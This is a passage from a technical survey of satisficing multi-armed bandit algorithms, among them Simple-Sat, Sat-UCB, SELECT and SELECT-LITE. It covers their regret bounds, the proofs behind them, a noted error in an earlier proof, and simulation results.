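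$\varepsilon$-TS can have much worse standard regret when several arms are good enough. With a best mean of 0.9 and a second-best of 0.85, it sometimes found that the second-best arm was above 0.8 while the best arm's average was below 0.8. It then stayed with the second-best arm and never discovered the better one, so its standard regret grew linearly on average. Over a shorter horizon, however, $\varepsilon$-TS may have lower standard regret than ordinary Thompson sampling. With a best mean of 0.5 and a smallest gap of 0.05, ordinary Thompson sampling overtook it only after about 20,000 steps.

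## A constant bound for a finite number of arms, 2023

An obvious way to find a good-enough arm is to test all the arms for a while, pick one that looks good enough and stay with it. A company does this when it shows visitors two versions of a web page for a few weeks and then keeps the better one. But the learner sometimes picks the wrong arm and then keeps using it without detecting the mistake.

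### Why a learner cannot explore once and then commit

Suppose the learner in the two-arm example (means of 0.7 and 0.5, noise of variance 1, $S = 0.6$) tries each arm 271 times and then commits to the one with the higher average. The worse arm has the higher average 1% of the time. The trials add 27 to satisficing regret. After that, the 1% chance of having committed to the worse arm, which is 0.1 below the threshold, adds 0.001 per step to the expected total, or about 1,000 over a million steps. The total keeps rising at this rate, which is why Michel and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both reject the approach.

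A longer test makes the mistake rarer. If the learner knows the horizon $T$, it can test until the chance of a mistake is $1/T$, so that mistakes add no more than 0.1 in expectation. That takes about 1,130 tries of each arm for a million steps and 2,474 for $10^{12}$ steps, and the test then adds 113 or 247 to satisficing regret. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, give the general rule for two arms with this kind of noise whose means differ by $\Delta$. For a small error probability $\delta$, each arm needs about

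$$\frac{4}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

tries, and with $\delta = 1/T$ this number grows like $\ln T$. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs only a quarter as many tries on average. That is the best a learner can do in the long run if it tries both arms equally often before it commits, so the logarithm remains.

Testing adds a lot of regret here only because half of the tries go to the poor arm. Tries of the good arm add no satisficing regret, so the learner can collect unlimited evidence about it. The learner needs a rule that keeps trying an arm that looks good enough and drops it if later results fall short.

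### Simple-Sat

The basic algorithm of Michel and colleagues, Simple-Sat, is such a rule. The learner knows the number of arms and the threshold $S$, and does the following:

1. Take each arm once.
2. At every later step, look at each arm's average reward so far. If at least one average is $S$ or higher, take the arm with the highest average.
3. If every average is below $S$, pick an arm at random, with the same probability for each.

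The learner does not need to know the horizon, the gaps or how noisy the rewards are. The idea comes from Bubeck and colleagues' rule for a learner that knows a value just below the best mean.

Suppose the first rewards in the two-arm example are 1.3 from the poor arm and 0.2 from the good one. The learner then stays with the poor arm. If all later rewards equaled the means, the poor arm's average would fall below 0.6 on its ninth try. The learner would then choose at random between the two arms until the good arm's average reached 0.6, on its fifth try, and would then stay with the good arm. With noisy rewards, the learner may go back and forth several times before it settles.

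### Why the total stays below a constant

The proof assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter 1, which holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. The average of $n$ rewards from an arm then exceeds the arm's true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, and the same bound applies to falling below the mean by $\varepsilon$ or more.

Write $\Delta_i^S = S - \mu_i$ for the satisficing gap of an arm below the threshold and $\Delta_S^* = \mu^* - S$ for the exceeding gap. If $\mu^* > S$, the expected satisficing regret of Simple-Sat is at most

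$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i < S}\left(\Delta_i^S + \frac{2}{\Delta_i^S} + \frac{2\Delta_i^S}{(\Delta_S^*)^2}\right)$$

for every horizon $T$.

To prove this, we count how often the learner takes any given arm $i$ below the threshold. The learner tries it once at the start. After that, the learner takes the arm either because its average is at least $S$ and higher than the others, or at random because every average is below $S$.

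In the first of these cases, the arm's average is too high by at least $\Delta_i^S$. The average changes only when the learner takes the arm. So for each $n$, the learner can take the arm at most once on the strength of its first $n$ rewards, because after that try the average includes another reward. The expected number of such tries is therefore at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} e^{-n(\Delta_i^S)^2/2} = \frac{1}{e^{(\Delta_i^S)^2/2} - 1} \;\le\; \frac{2}{(\Delta_i^S)^2}.$$

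The random tries are harder to count, because the learner may keep picking at random for a long time after a run of bad luck. Whenever it picks at random, it takes each of the $K$ arms with probability $1/K$, so arm $i$ and the best arm get the same expected number of random tries over any horizon. It is therefore enough to count the random tries of the best arm.

The algorithm can try the best arm at random only while that arm's average is below $S$, and therefore at least $\Delta_S^*$ below its true mean. Each such try adds a reward to the average, so by the same argument as before, the expected number of these tries is at most $2/(\Delta_S^*)^2$. A long run of random picks gives the best arm many new rewards, which pull its average back above $S$ and end the run.

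Altogether, the learner takes arm $i$ at most

$$1 + \frac{2}{(\Delta_i^S)^2} + \frac{2}{(\Delta_S^*)^2}$$

times in expectation. Multiplying by the shortfall $\Delta_i^S$ and adding up the arms below $S$ gives the bound. The horizon never enters, because both sums run over the number of tries of a single arm and converge even if that number has no limit.

*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) had already shown bounded regret for this problem when the learner knows its thresholds, and had noted the conflict with the logarithmic lower bound that Reverdy and colleagues claimed. Michel and colleagues gave a much simpler algorithm and showed that regret of order $1/\Delta_i^S$ is unavoidable in the worst case. They left open whether the last term of their bound is necessary.

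### How large the constant is

The earlier problem with twenty evenly spaced arms and $S = 0.8$ is Setting 1 in the simulations of Michel and colleagues. Four of its arms meet the threshold. The table gives the bound's three terms for this problem and for the two-arm example.

| Source of satisficing regret | Two-arm example | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First try of each arm | 0.1 | 7 |
| Bad arms whose averages reach $S$ | 20 | 135 |
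| Random picks | 20 | 604 |
| Bound for any horizon | 40.1 | 746 |

Random picks account for most of the bound in Setting 1 because Simple-Sat makes them without regard to how poorly an arm has performed. The arm with mean 0 gets as many random picks as the arm with mean 0.75, up to 89 each in expectation, but each pick adds 0.8 to the satisficing regret instead of 0.05.

A constant bound of 746 guarantees very little over a short horizon. A learner that picked a random arm at each step of Setting 1 would lose 0.34 per step on average, so it would take about 2,200 steps to reach 746. Before then, the theorem does not show that Simple-Sat is better than picking at random. At the Lai–Robbins rate, UCB1 would take roughly 90 million steps to accumulate a satisficing regret of 746.

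The theorem establishes that Simple-Sat's total regret stops growing, but the actual total should be well below the bound. Using the exact probabilities for Gaussian noise changes each 2 in the formula to 1/2, which lowers the bound for Setting 1 to about 192. A learner picking at random reaches that total after about 560 steps. The proof is also loose because it counts every step at which the best arm's average is below $S$ as a possible random pick, though the learner picks at random only if the averages of the other three satisficing arms are below $S$ as well.

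Michel and colleagues also adapted the more refined exploration rule of Bubeck and colleagues. Their version keeps the inverse-square probabilities but bases them on each average's distance from $S$. Its general bound is about 358 in the two-arm example, far worse than Simple-Sat's 40. But the refined rule's bound increases much less when the threshold is close to the best mean. At $S = 0.69$, it is about 376, while Simple-Sat's bound rises to about 3,800.

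### Sat-UCB, for thresholds that may be out of reach

Like the rule of Bubeck and colleagues, Simple-Sat does badly if no arm meets the threshold. With $S = 0.8$ in the two-arm example, the learner ends up picking arms at random forever, and its standard regret grows by 0.1 per step. A learner that dropped the threshold and looked for the best arm could keep its standard regret logarithmic.

Sat-UCB gives the learner a way to notice that a threshold is probably out of reach. It adds an upper confidence bound for each arm,

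$$\mathrm{UCB}_i(t) = \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln f(t)}{n_i}}, \qquad f(t) = 1 + t\ln^2 t,$$

much like the one in UCB1. After one try of each arm, the learner chooses as follows:

1. If some averages are $S$ or higher, take any arm with such an average.
2. If no average reaches $S$ but some upper bounds do, pick at random among the arms whose upper bounds are $S$ or higher.
3. If every upper bound is below $S$, take the arm with the highest upper bound, as UCB1 does.

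The learner now picks at random only from arms that might still be good enough. Once the data have nearly ruled out every arm, it behaves like an ordinary bandit algorithm.

When $\mu^* > S$, the expected satisficing regret of Sat-UCB is at most

$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i < S}\left(\Delta_i^S + \frac{2}{\Delta_i^S} + \frac{7\Delta_i^S}{(\Delta_S^*)^2}\right).$$

The only change is from 2 to 7 in the last term. Whenever the best arm's upper bound is at least $S$, that arm is a candidate for the random pick and is at least as likely to be picked as any bad arm. The earlier comparison therefore still works and again gives $2/(\Delta_S^*)^2$.

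The other 5 covers steps at which the best arm's upper bound falls below $S$ by chance. At step $t$, after $n$ tries of the best arm, the probability of this is at most $e^{-n(\Delta_S^*)^2/2}/f(t)$. Summing over $n$ gives at most $2/\bigl((\Delta_S^*)^2 f(t)\bigr)$. Because $f(t)$ grows slightly faster than $t$, $1/f(t)$ sums to less than 2.5 over all steps, so the expected number of such steps is at most $5/(\Delta_S^*)^2$.

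This bound is about 90 for the two-arm example and about 2,258 for Setting 1. Much of the increase comes from a shortcut in the proof, which counts these unlucky steps once for each bad arm, although the learner pulls only one arm per step. In Setting 1 there are at most 222 such steps in expectation, and each adds at most 0.8 to the regret, so together they add at most 178. Counting them only once lowers the bound to about 924.

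When $\mu^* \le S$, Sat-UCB has logarithmic standard regret. In the long run, its regret divided by $\ln T$ is at most

$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i < \mu^*} \frac{2}{\mu^* - \mu_i},$$

which is the lowest rate that the Lai–Robbins bound allows for Gaussian noise of variance 1. The proof is almost the same as for UCB1. The usual analysis already counts every step at which an inferior arm's upper bound is above $\mu^*$. If $S$ is at least $\mu^*$, an arm whose average or upper bound reaches $S$ also has an upper bound of at least $\mu^*$, so the steps that Sat-UCB spends on such arms are already part of the count. In Setting 1 with $S = 1$, this rate adds about 327 to standard regret each time the horizon becomes ten times longer.

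Sat-UCB can therefore be used without knowing in advance whether the threshold is attainable. The operator who wants 99% of requests to finish in time gets a constant total shortfall if some configuration does better than 99%, and otherwise gets roughly the same performance as with UCB1. If the best configuration reaches exactly 99%, only the logarithmic guarantee applies.

### Sat-UCB+ and its missing proof

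The constant bound for Sat-UCB holds no matter how the learner chooses among several arms with averages above $S$. Michel and colleagues tried three rules. The one that worked best in simulations takes the arm with the largest share of its confidence interval above $S$, where the interval extends equally far above and below the arm's average. The others were to take the arm with the highest average and to take the arm with the highest upper bound.

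Suppose that at step 1,000, with $S = 0.6$, one arm has an average of 0.9 after 20 tries and another has an average of 0.7 after 900 tries. The first arm's interval runs from about −0.14 to 1.94, with 64% of it above 0.6. The second arm's runs from 0.55 to 0.85, with 82% above 0.6. The learner takes the second arm, which has a lower average but many more tries. This suits satisficing because a mean further above $S$ would bring no benefit.

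Sat-UCB+ uses the same rule but replaces the random picks with the arm that has the highest upper bound whenever no average reaches $S$. This simplification seems sensible because UCB1 generally explores better than random picking, but the proof for Sat-UCB depends on the random picks, which guarantee that the best arm gets new rewards at least as often as any bad arm. A learner following upper bounds may take a bad arm many times in a row while the best arm's average stays low.

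An earlier version of the 2023 paper claimed a constant bound for what was essentially Sat-UCB+. Michel and colleagues thank a reviewer for finding an error in the proof. Michel's internship report contains a proof for a close relative of this algorithm, and the error is probably the one visible there. That proof has to limit how often the learner takes a bad arm while the best arm's average is below $S$. It does so by adding up, over $n$, the probability that the best arm's first $n$ rewards average below $S$. This sum counts each $n$ only once, but the best arm gets no new rewards while the learner takes the bad arm, so its average can stay below $S$ for many steps at the same $n$.

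The regret of Sat-UCB+ may still be bounded, even though the proof failed. The upper bound of a neglected arm rises slowly, so the learner eventually returns to the best arm. No one has published an example in which the regret is unbounded. In November 2026, Shinriki and colleagues still described the algorithm's theoretical guarantee as not fully established.

### Simulations with an attainable threshold

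Michel and colleagues tested Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ on three problems, each with twenty arms and Gaussian noise of variance 1, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Rewards of 0 or 1 gave similar results.

| | Means of the arms | Attainable $S$ | Unattainable $S$ | Constant bound for Sat-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0, 0.05, …, 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 2,258 |
| Setting 2 | $\sqrt{i/20}$ for $i = 1, \dots, 20$ | 0.92 | 1.1 | 5,466 |
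| Setting 3 | nineteen at 0, one at 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 352 |

Setting 2 is harder than Setting 1 because the good arms lie closer together and closer to the threshold. Michel and colleagues count three satisficing arms in Setting 2, but their formula gives four, since the seventeenth arm has a mean of 0.922. Three would be right if the arms were numbered from 0. Setting 3 is meant to be very easy.

They compared the two algorithms with four others:

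- UCB1, with the same confidence intervals as Sat-UCB.
- UCBα, which tries to keep standard regret low and also to identify the best arm. They extended it from two arms to twenty by dropping arms that it had identified as inferior.
- UCL, a Bayesian relative of UCB1 that looks for the best arm.
- The satisficing version of UCL by Reverdy and colleagues, which takes any arm whose upper limit is above $S$.

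The last of these does not specify how to choose among several eligible arms, so Michel and colleagues tried various ways and used the one that worked best. They also set the algorithm's main parameter to 1, as the original paper suggests. This value performed best, although according to the 2021 correction the theory holds only for values above 4/3.

Sat-UCB's satisficing regret levelled off in Settings 1 and 2, while that of all four rivals kept rising. In one run that Michel and colleagues plotted arm by arm, Sat-UCB soon settled on a satisficing arm, while UCB1 went on exploring. Sat-UCB had higher regret in Setting 2 than in Setting 1, as the bounds suggest. Sat-UCB+ had the lowest regret in both settings and, in Setting 1, varied much less from run to run than any version of Sat-UCB.

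Ordinary UCL also did better than its satisficing version, which surprised Michel and colleagues. The satisficing version probably did worse because it tests upper limits against $S$, which keeps bad arms eligible for longer.

In Setting 3, where only the best arm meets the threshold, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ did equally well, and UCBα's regret was also close to constant.

A flat regret curve is weaker evidence for Sat-UCB+ than for Sat-UCB, because no theorem supports Sat-UCB+. If one run in a hundred got stuck on a bad arm forever, expected regret would grow linearly, but a set of 100 runs would still have a 37% chance of including no stuck run. A later test by Feng and colleagues makes this particular worry less pressing. They used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 and 5,000 runs. Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ both added barely any regret after about 2,500 steps, and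 Sat-UCB+ had the lower total. Thompson sampling had not leveled off by 7,000 steps, the longest horizon. The method that Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz designed for a known best mean, run with $S$ in place of that mean, leveled off only after about 6,000 steps and had the highest total regret of all.

Other satisficing rules can do better than Sat-UCB+ on some problems. Shinriki and colleagues compared it with their own rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, on eight arms that pay 1 with randomly drawn probabilities and 0 otherwise. Their learner takes the arm with the highest value of

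$$n_i(\hat\mu_i - S),$$

which is its total surplus or shortfall against $S$ so far. This is the score that Gilboa and Schmeidler used in 1996, with the aspiration level held fixed. A long record counts in an arm's favour when its average is above $S$ and against it when the average is below. When $S$ lay midway between the best and second-best means, this rule had lower standard regret than Sat-UCB+ over 1,000 runs. Only the best arm meets such a threshold, so the result says little about problems with several good-enough arms.

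### Simulations with an unattainable threshold

When no arm met the threshold, Michel and colleagues compared Sat-UCB with UCB1 on standard regret. Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse and caught up only over longer horizons. At the start, nearly every arm's upper bound is above $S$, so Sat-UCB picks almost uniformly at random and wastes many steps on poor arms.

Sat-UCB+ did much better than UCB1 over short horizons and about equally well later. It has no random phase, and early on some arm often has an average above $S$ by chance, which keeps the learner on an arm that is at least fairly good. The effect was strongest when $S was only slightly above the best mean. In Setting 1, where the best mean is 0.95, the standard regret of Sat-UCB+ was nearly constant for thresholds close to that value, because an average above such a threshold is a good sign that the arm is the best one. The choice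 of $S$ made little difference to Sat-UCB.

Neither algorithm did best everywhere. In Setting 3 with $S = 1.1$, both versions of UCL had lower standard regret than the other algorithms.

### What more arms do to the constant

All of these bounds are sums over the arms below $S$, so they grow with the number of such arms. In his internship report, Michel tested the close relative of Sat-UCB+ with 20 and with 200 arms that give rewards of 1 or 0, averaging over 50 runs. It outperformed UCB1, Thompson sampling and a rule that explores at random less and less often, and was the only algorithm with constant satisficing regret. Its regret was higher with 200 arms than with 20, but the increase seemed larger for the standard algorithms, except possibly Thompson sampling.

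In the worst case, a satisficing learner must still explore every arm. Michel and colleagues point out that satisficing only limits how much exploration each arm needs. A lucky learner might find a satisficing arm on its first try and need no others, just as Simon's house seller might accept the first offer. But Simple-Sat, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ all begin by taking every arm once, so they would never finish this round if there were more arms than steps.

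## Very many or continuous options, and the risk of rare large losses, 2024–2026

When a seller can charge any price or a doctor can prescribe any dose, a learner cannot try every arm even once. Suppose a price $x$ between 0 and 1 has a mean reward of $0.7 - |x - 0.5|$, and $S$ is 0.6. Every price from 0.4 to 0.6 is good enough. A price of 0.39 misses the threshold by 0.01, a price of 0.399 misses it by 0.001, and prices even closer to 0.4 miss it by less, so the satisficing gap is zero. The bounds for Simple-Sat and Sat-UCB divide by this gap, so they are infinite.

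Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that these algorithms find a good arm by ruling out bad ones. Arms just below the threshold take the most tries to rule out. Ruling out a price of 0.399 could take about a million tries and add 1,000 to satisficing regret, and prices even closer to 0.4 would add even more.

Restricting the learner to a grid of prices doesn't help much. If $S$ were 0.66, only prices from 0.46 to 0.54 would be good enough, and a grid of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 would contain none of them. Satisficing regret would then grow in proportion to the horizon. A finer grid would contain some good prices, but also more bad ones, including some that fall just short of the threshold. A stricter test for arms that look good enough would remove these near misses faster, but it would often reject every arm, forcing the learner to go back to picking at random.

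In the slides for their conference talk, Feng and colleagues point out that "all we need is ONE satisficing arm", so the learner doesn't need to rule out the bad arms. Russo and Van Roy's satisficing Thompson sampling had already applied this idea to large sets of arms. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a similar bound that does not depend on the number of actions, but notes that if a single action has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, the learner can do no better than try them all. *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) extends lenient regret to smooth reward functions and also studies how to find a single point above a known threshold.

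### How SELECT finds and tests a candidate

Feng and colleagues presented their algorithm, SELECT, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It relies on a standard bandit algorithm to do the exploring, and any algorithm that suits the problem will do. SELECT works in rounds, and in round $i$ the learner does the following:

1. Run the standard algorithm for $t_i$ steps.
2. Pick one of those steps at random. The arm taken at that step becomes the candidate.
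3. Take the candidate $T_i$ times.
4. Keep taking the candidate for as long as its lower confidence bound is at least $S$. When the bound falls below $S$, start the next round.

If the candidate's average is $\hat\mu$ after $n$ tries in steps 3 and 4, its lower confidence bound is

$$\hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln n}{n}}.$$

The table shows the schedule when the standard algorithm's regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for the price example.

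| Round | Steps of search | Tries of the candidate before the test | Margin subtracted at the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 0.05 |

The random draw works because the candidate's expected mean equals the average mean of the arms the standard algorithm chose. If that algorithm has a standard regret of 40 over 1,000 steps, the candidate is on average 0.04 below the best mean. Longer searches have lower regret per step, so this expected distance eventually becomes much smaller than the exceeding gap, $\Delta_S^* = \mu^* - S$. From then on, most candidates have means of at least $S$.

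The learner must then try the candidate arm many times, because in a continuum the search may have tried that exact arm only once. After ten tries the margin is still 0.96, almost the whole range of rewards, so even an excellent arm would fail the test.

The test uses the lower confidence bound to drop arms just below $S$ quickly. An arm below $S$ passes only if its observed average exceeds its true mean by more than the margin. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of this after $n$ tries is at most $1/n^8$. Once testing starts, the learner therefore tries a bad candidate again less than once on average, however close its mean is to $S$. A test based on the average itself, as in Simple-Sat, could keep an arm just below $S$ for a very long time.

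Such a strict test also rejects good arms. In the price example, even the best price is only 0.1 above the threshold, so it will almost certainly fail until the margin drops below 0.1 in round 6. The first five rounds take 2,728 steps, but the learner's choices improve during that time and many already meet $S$.

Feng and colleagues checked that SELECT needs all its parts by removing them one at a time. The arms were points in a square, and about 4.6% of them met the threshold. When the learner drew candidates at random from the whole square, satisficing regret grew almost linearly. Without the repeated tries before the test, or without the test itself, regret rose sharply each time the horizon passed certain lengths. The learner then ended almost every round soon after the search, even if it had found a good arm.

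Lengthening the rounds over time also matters, because with rounds of fixed length the candidates never improved and regret grew linearly. Multiplying the parameter that sets the lengths by factors from 0.5 to 5 made little difference.

### A constant that depends on the exceeding gap

Feng and colleagues assume that the standard algorithm's expected standard regret over $t$ steps is at most

$$C\, t^{\alpha} (\ln t)^{\beta}, \qquad C \ge 1,\quad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha < 1,\quad \beta \ge 0,$$

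for every problem in the class. The regret per step then tends to zero, but the algorithm need not be the best available. If some arm meets $S$, the expected satisficing regret of SELECT is at most the smaller of

$$C^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_S^*}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} \quad\text{and}\quad C\,T^{\alpha},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first of these does not depend on the horizon or on how close the bad arms are to $S$.

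The constant is roughly the regret the standard algorithm accumulates before it gets within $\Delta_S^*$ of the best arm. The search produces good candidates once its regret per step, about $C t^{\alpha - 1}$, falls to $\Delta_S^*$. That takes about $(C/\Delta_S^*)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ steps, and the regret over that many steps is the first expression.

The proof has to show that later rounds add little regret. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on expected regret doubles from one round to the next. Once the rounds are long enough, each ends with probability at most 1/4. This allows 1/8 for the chance that the candidate's mean is less than halfway from $S$ up to the best mean, and 1/8 for bad luck in testing a better candidate. Each further round is therefore at most a quarter as likely to happen as the one before, while its regret bound is twice as large. The bound on its expected contribution halves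 each time, so the sum stays finite.

The first expression is finite only if the exceeding gap is positive. If $S$ equals the best mean, the gap is zero and only the growing bound $C\,T^\alpha$ remains. The learner doesn't need to know the gap because the schedule doesn't depend on it.

The constants in the proof are very loose. With four arms, an exceeding gap of 0.1 and a UCB algorithm for the search, the proof guarantees the failure probability of 1/4 only from round 16. The search in that round alone takes more than four billion steps. In a simulation of such a problem, a variant of SELECT levelled off after about 2,500 steps.

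If no arm meets $S$, SELECT's standard regret is at most of order $C\,T^\alpha$, again up to logarithmic factors. This bound roughly matches the standard algorithm's, so the learner can use SELECT without knowing whether the threshold is attainable. For a finite number of arms, the bound is weaker than Sat-UCB's logarithmic one.

### Concave and Lipschitz rewards

A learner facing infinitely many arms has to assume something about how their rewards are related. A common assumption is that the mean reward is a concave function of the arm, so it has a single peak. Revenue often has this shape, rising with the price up to a point and then falling. A weaker assumption is that the function is Lipschitz, so the means of two arms differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The function may then have many peaks, and a bad arm gives information only about its neighbours.

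For concave rewards, Feng and colleagues use a 2011 algorithm by Alekh Agarwal and coauthors whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. This gives $\alpha = 1/2$ and a satisficing regret of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\Delta_S^*},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, such as the number of products to price. The polynomial is enormous. The constant $C$ for that algorithm grows roughly like $d^{16}$, and SELECT's bound contains its square. For more than one dimension, the theorem shows that a constant exists but says almost nothing useful about its size.

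For Lipschitz rewards, the learner can run a UCB algorithm on a grid that gets finer as the search gets longer. With $\alpha = (d+1)/(d+2)$, the bound is of order

$$\frac{L^d}{(\Delta_S^*)^{d+1}}.$$

Halving the exceeding gap doubles the bound for concave rewards. For Lipschitz rewards, it multiplies the bound by 4 in one dimension, by 8 in two and by 64 in five.

No algorithm can do much better in terms of the gap. To prove this for concave rewards, Feng and colleagues construct two hill-shaped reward functions that are hard to tell apart. With an exceeding gap of 0.005, for example, both functions peak at 0.5, one at −0.1 and the other at 0.1, and $S$ is 0.495. The good arms lie between about −0.17 and −0.03 in the first case and between about 0.03 and 0.17 in the second, so no arm is good enough in both. Each arm's mean differs by at most 0.04 between the two. With a gap of $\Delta$,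 the learner needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ rewards to tell which function it faces. Until then, in at least one of the cases, it often takes arms that fall short of $S$ by $\Delta$ or more, so its total shortfall is of order $1/\Delta$.

Feng and colleagues' expanded paper adds a Lipschitz version of the lower bound, in which the mean reward is flat except for one small bump. For example, with $L = 1$ and an exceeding gap $\Delta$ of 0.01, the mean reward is 0.5 on the flat part and 0.52 at the top of the bump, and the threshold $S$ is 0.51. The bump can then be in any of 25 places in one dimension, 625 in two and 15,625 in three. Samples taken away from the bump don't indicate where it is, so the learner has to treat each place like a separate arm. The lower bound is of order $L^d/\Delta^{d+1}$, which matches SELECT's bound up to logarithmic factors.

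Some problems have a finite number of options but far too many to try. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (Özyıldırım, Yaycı and colleagues, 2026) studies a radio network that must choose a transmitter, a beam direction and a data rate for each user. With ten users and twenty possibilities for each, there could be about ten trillion combinations. After each step, the learner sees which users received their data, so trying one combination also gives information about all others that share any parts with it.

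The SAT-CTS algorithm combines cautious estimates with Thompson sampling. Its satisficing regret stays below a constant if some combination exceeds the target for average data throughput. Otherwise, its standard regret is at most of order $(\log T)^2$. The proof applies to a version that discards what it has learned each time it returns to Thompson sampling. In simulations, this version had lower average satisficing regret than ordinary Thompson sampling at most of the attainable targets tested, and a version that keeps the information had lower regret at all of them.

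### Rare runs with very large losses

An algorithm can have a low expected regret and still do terribly in a few runs. A retailer that manages its stock with such an algorithm only once would care about that risk as well as about the average. In their expanded paper, Feng and colleagues call satisficing regret light-tailed if, for some $\zeta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(R_T^S > x) \;\le\; \Lambda_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^{\zeta}}{\Lambda_2}\right)$$

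for every $x$ up to $T$. Here $\Lambda_1$ may grow at most like a power of $T$, and $\Lambda_2$ at most like a power of $\log T$. Otherwise the regret is heavy-tailed.

SELECT is heavy-tailed on a very easy problem with two arms, whose means are 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5. Feng and colleagues show that

$$\Pr\!\left(R_T^S \ge \frac{T}{14}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\exp\!\left(-2(\ln T)^2\right)$$

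for $T \ge 8$, provided the standard algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, and each search is at least 50% likely to include every arm. This holds even if the standard algorithm itself is light-tailed.

The bad runs come from the random draw of a candidate arm. Even if a search of $t_i$ steps includes the bad arm just once, the learner has a $1/t_i$ chance of drawing it. If it does, it must take that arm $T_i$ times before the test. Each round is about four times as long as the one before, so about seven unlucky draws in a row can spoil 10,000 steps.

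For $T = 10{,}000$, the formula gives a lower bound of about $10^{-74}$ on the probability, so the true probability could be higher. The result shows that SELECT fails the definition of a light tail for very large $T$, but not that this event is a practical concern.

### How SELECT-LITE makes large losses rarer

Feng and colleagues changed two things to get a light-tailed version, SELECT-LITE. The rounds grow much more slowly, with a search of $\lceil i^{1/\zeta - 1} \rceil$ steps in round $i$. The test is also stricter. After $k$ further tries, for a total of $n$, the learner subtracts

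$$\sqrt{\frac{k^\zeta + c_\zeta}{n}}$$

from the candidate's average, where $c_\zeta$ is a constant that depends only on $\zeta$. The probability that a bad arm is still passing after $k$ such tries is then at most of order $e^{-k^\zeta}$, whereas SELECT's test guarantees only a power of $k$.

Slower growth matters because a large loss then requires many more failed rounds. Suppose each round fails with probability 1/4. Under SELECT's schedule, six rounds are enough to fill 10,000 steps, and the probability that all six fail is 1 in 4,096. Under SELECT-LITE with $\zeta = 0.4$, filling 10,000 steps takes more than 40 rounds, and the probability that they all fail is below $10^{-24}$. In general, a loss of size $x$ under SELECT-LITE takes on the order of $x^\zeta$ failed rounds, so its probability falls like $e^{-c x^\zeta}$ for some constant $c$.

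This argument counts every step of a search as a possible loss of 1, so the result doesn't depend on how the standard algorithm's regret varies from run to run. SELECT-LITE can therefore use a heavy-tailed algorithm such as Thompson sampling and still have light-tailed satisficing regret when $\mu^* > S$. For a given problem, the same light-tailed bound holds for all horizons.

Protecting against rare large losses increases the expected regret, and stronger protection increases it more. The table shows the powers in the bounds, without logarithmic factors, when the standard algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

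| Algorithm | Satisficing regret, attainable $S$ | Standard regret, unattainable $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | $(1/\Delta_S^*)^{1}$ | $T^{0.5}$ |
| SELECT-LITE, $\zeta = 0.1$ | $(1/\Delta_S^*)^{1.36}$ | $T^{0.55}$ |
| SELECT-LITE, $\zeta = 0.4$ | $(1/\Delta_S^*)^{3.89}$ | $T^{0.7}$ |

The satisficing bound is still constant in $T$, which is surprising given earlier results on standard regret. Feng and colleagues cite Lin Fan and Peter Glynn, who showed that when UCB and Thompson sampling are tuned for the lowest expected regret, their regret is proportional to $T$ with probability at least of order $1/T$. David Simchi-Levi, Zeyu Zheng and Feng Zhu then proved that any algorithm with logarithmic expected regret has a heavy-tailed regret distribution. Any light-tailed algorithm must have expected standard regret that grows like a power of $T$ on some fixed problem.

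The earlier two-arm example helps explain the conflict: reducing the risk of wrongly dismissing a good arm takes more tries of the poor one, and each try adds to standard regret. Over a million steps, the learner needed about 691 tries of the poor arm to keep that risk at $1/T$. Lowering it to $e^{-T^{0.4}}$ takes about 12,600 tries, which add about 2,500 to standard regret instead of 138.

A satisficing learner avoids this conflict because more tries of an arm that meets $S$ add no satisficing regret. With a stricter test, the learner drops an arm that misses $S$ sooner. A good arm needs more tries to pass, so the learner may go through more rounds before it settles, but the number of extra rounds depends on the exceeding gap, not on the horizon.

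This works only if the threshold is attainable. If it isn't, SELECT-LITE may spend much of its time running the standard algorithm, and if that algorithm's regret is heavy-tailed, SELECT-LITE's standard regret can be too. For finitely many arms, Feng and colleagues give another version whose regret is light-tailed whether or not the threshold is attainable, but it needs a standard algorithm with light-tailed regret.

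### Simulations

Feng and colleagues tested SELECT on three artificial problems and one based on real sales data. In each case, its average satisficing regret levelled off when the threshold was attainable.

| Problem | Best mean | Attainable $S$ | Arms that meet $S$ | SELECT flat after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arms | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 of 4 | 2,500 steps |
| Concave, one dimension | 1 | 0.3 | 42% | 500 steps |
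| Lipschitz, two dimensions | 1 | 0.5 | 5.6% | 500 steps |
| Avocado prices | 8.5 | 8 | 26% | 3,000 steps |

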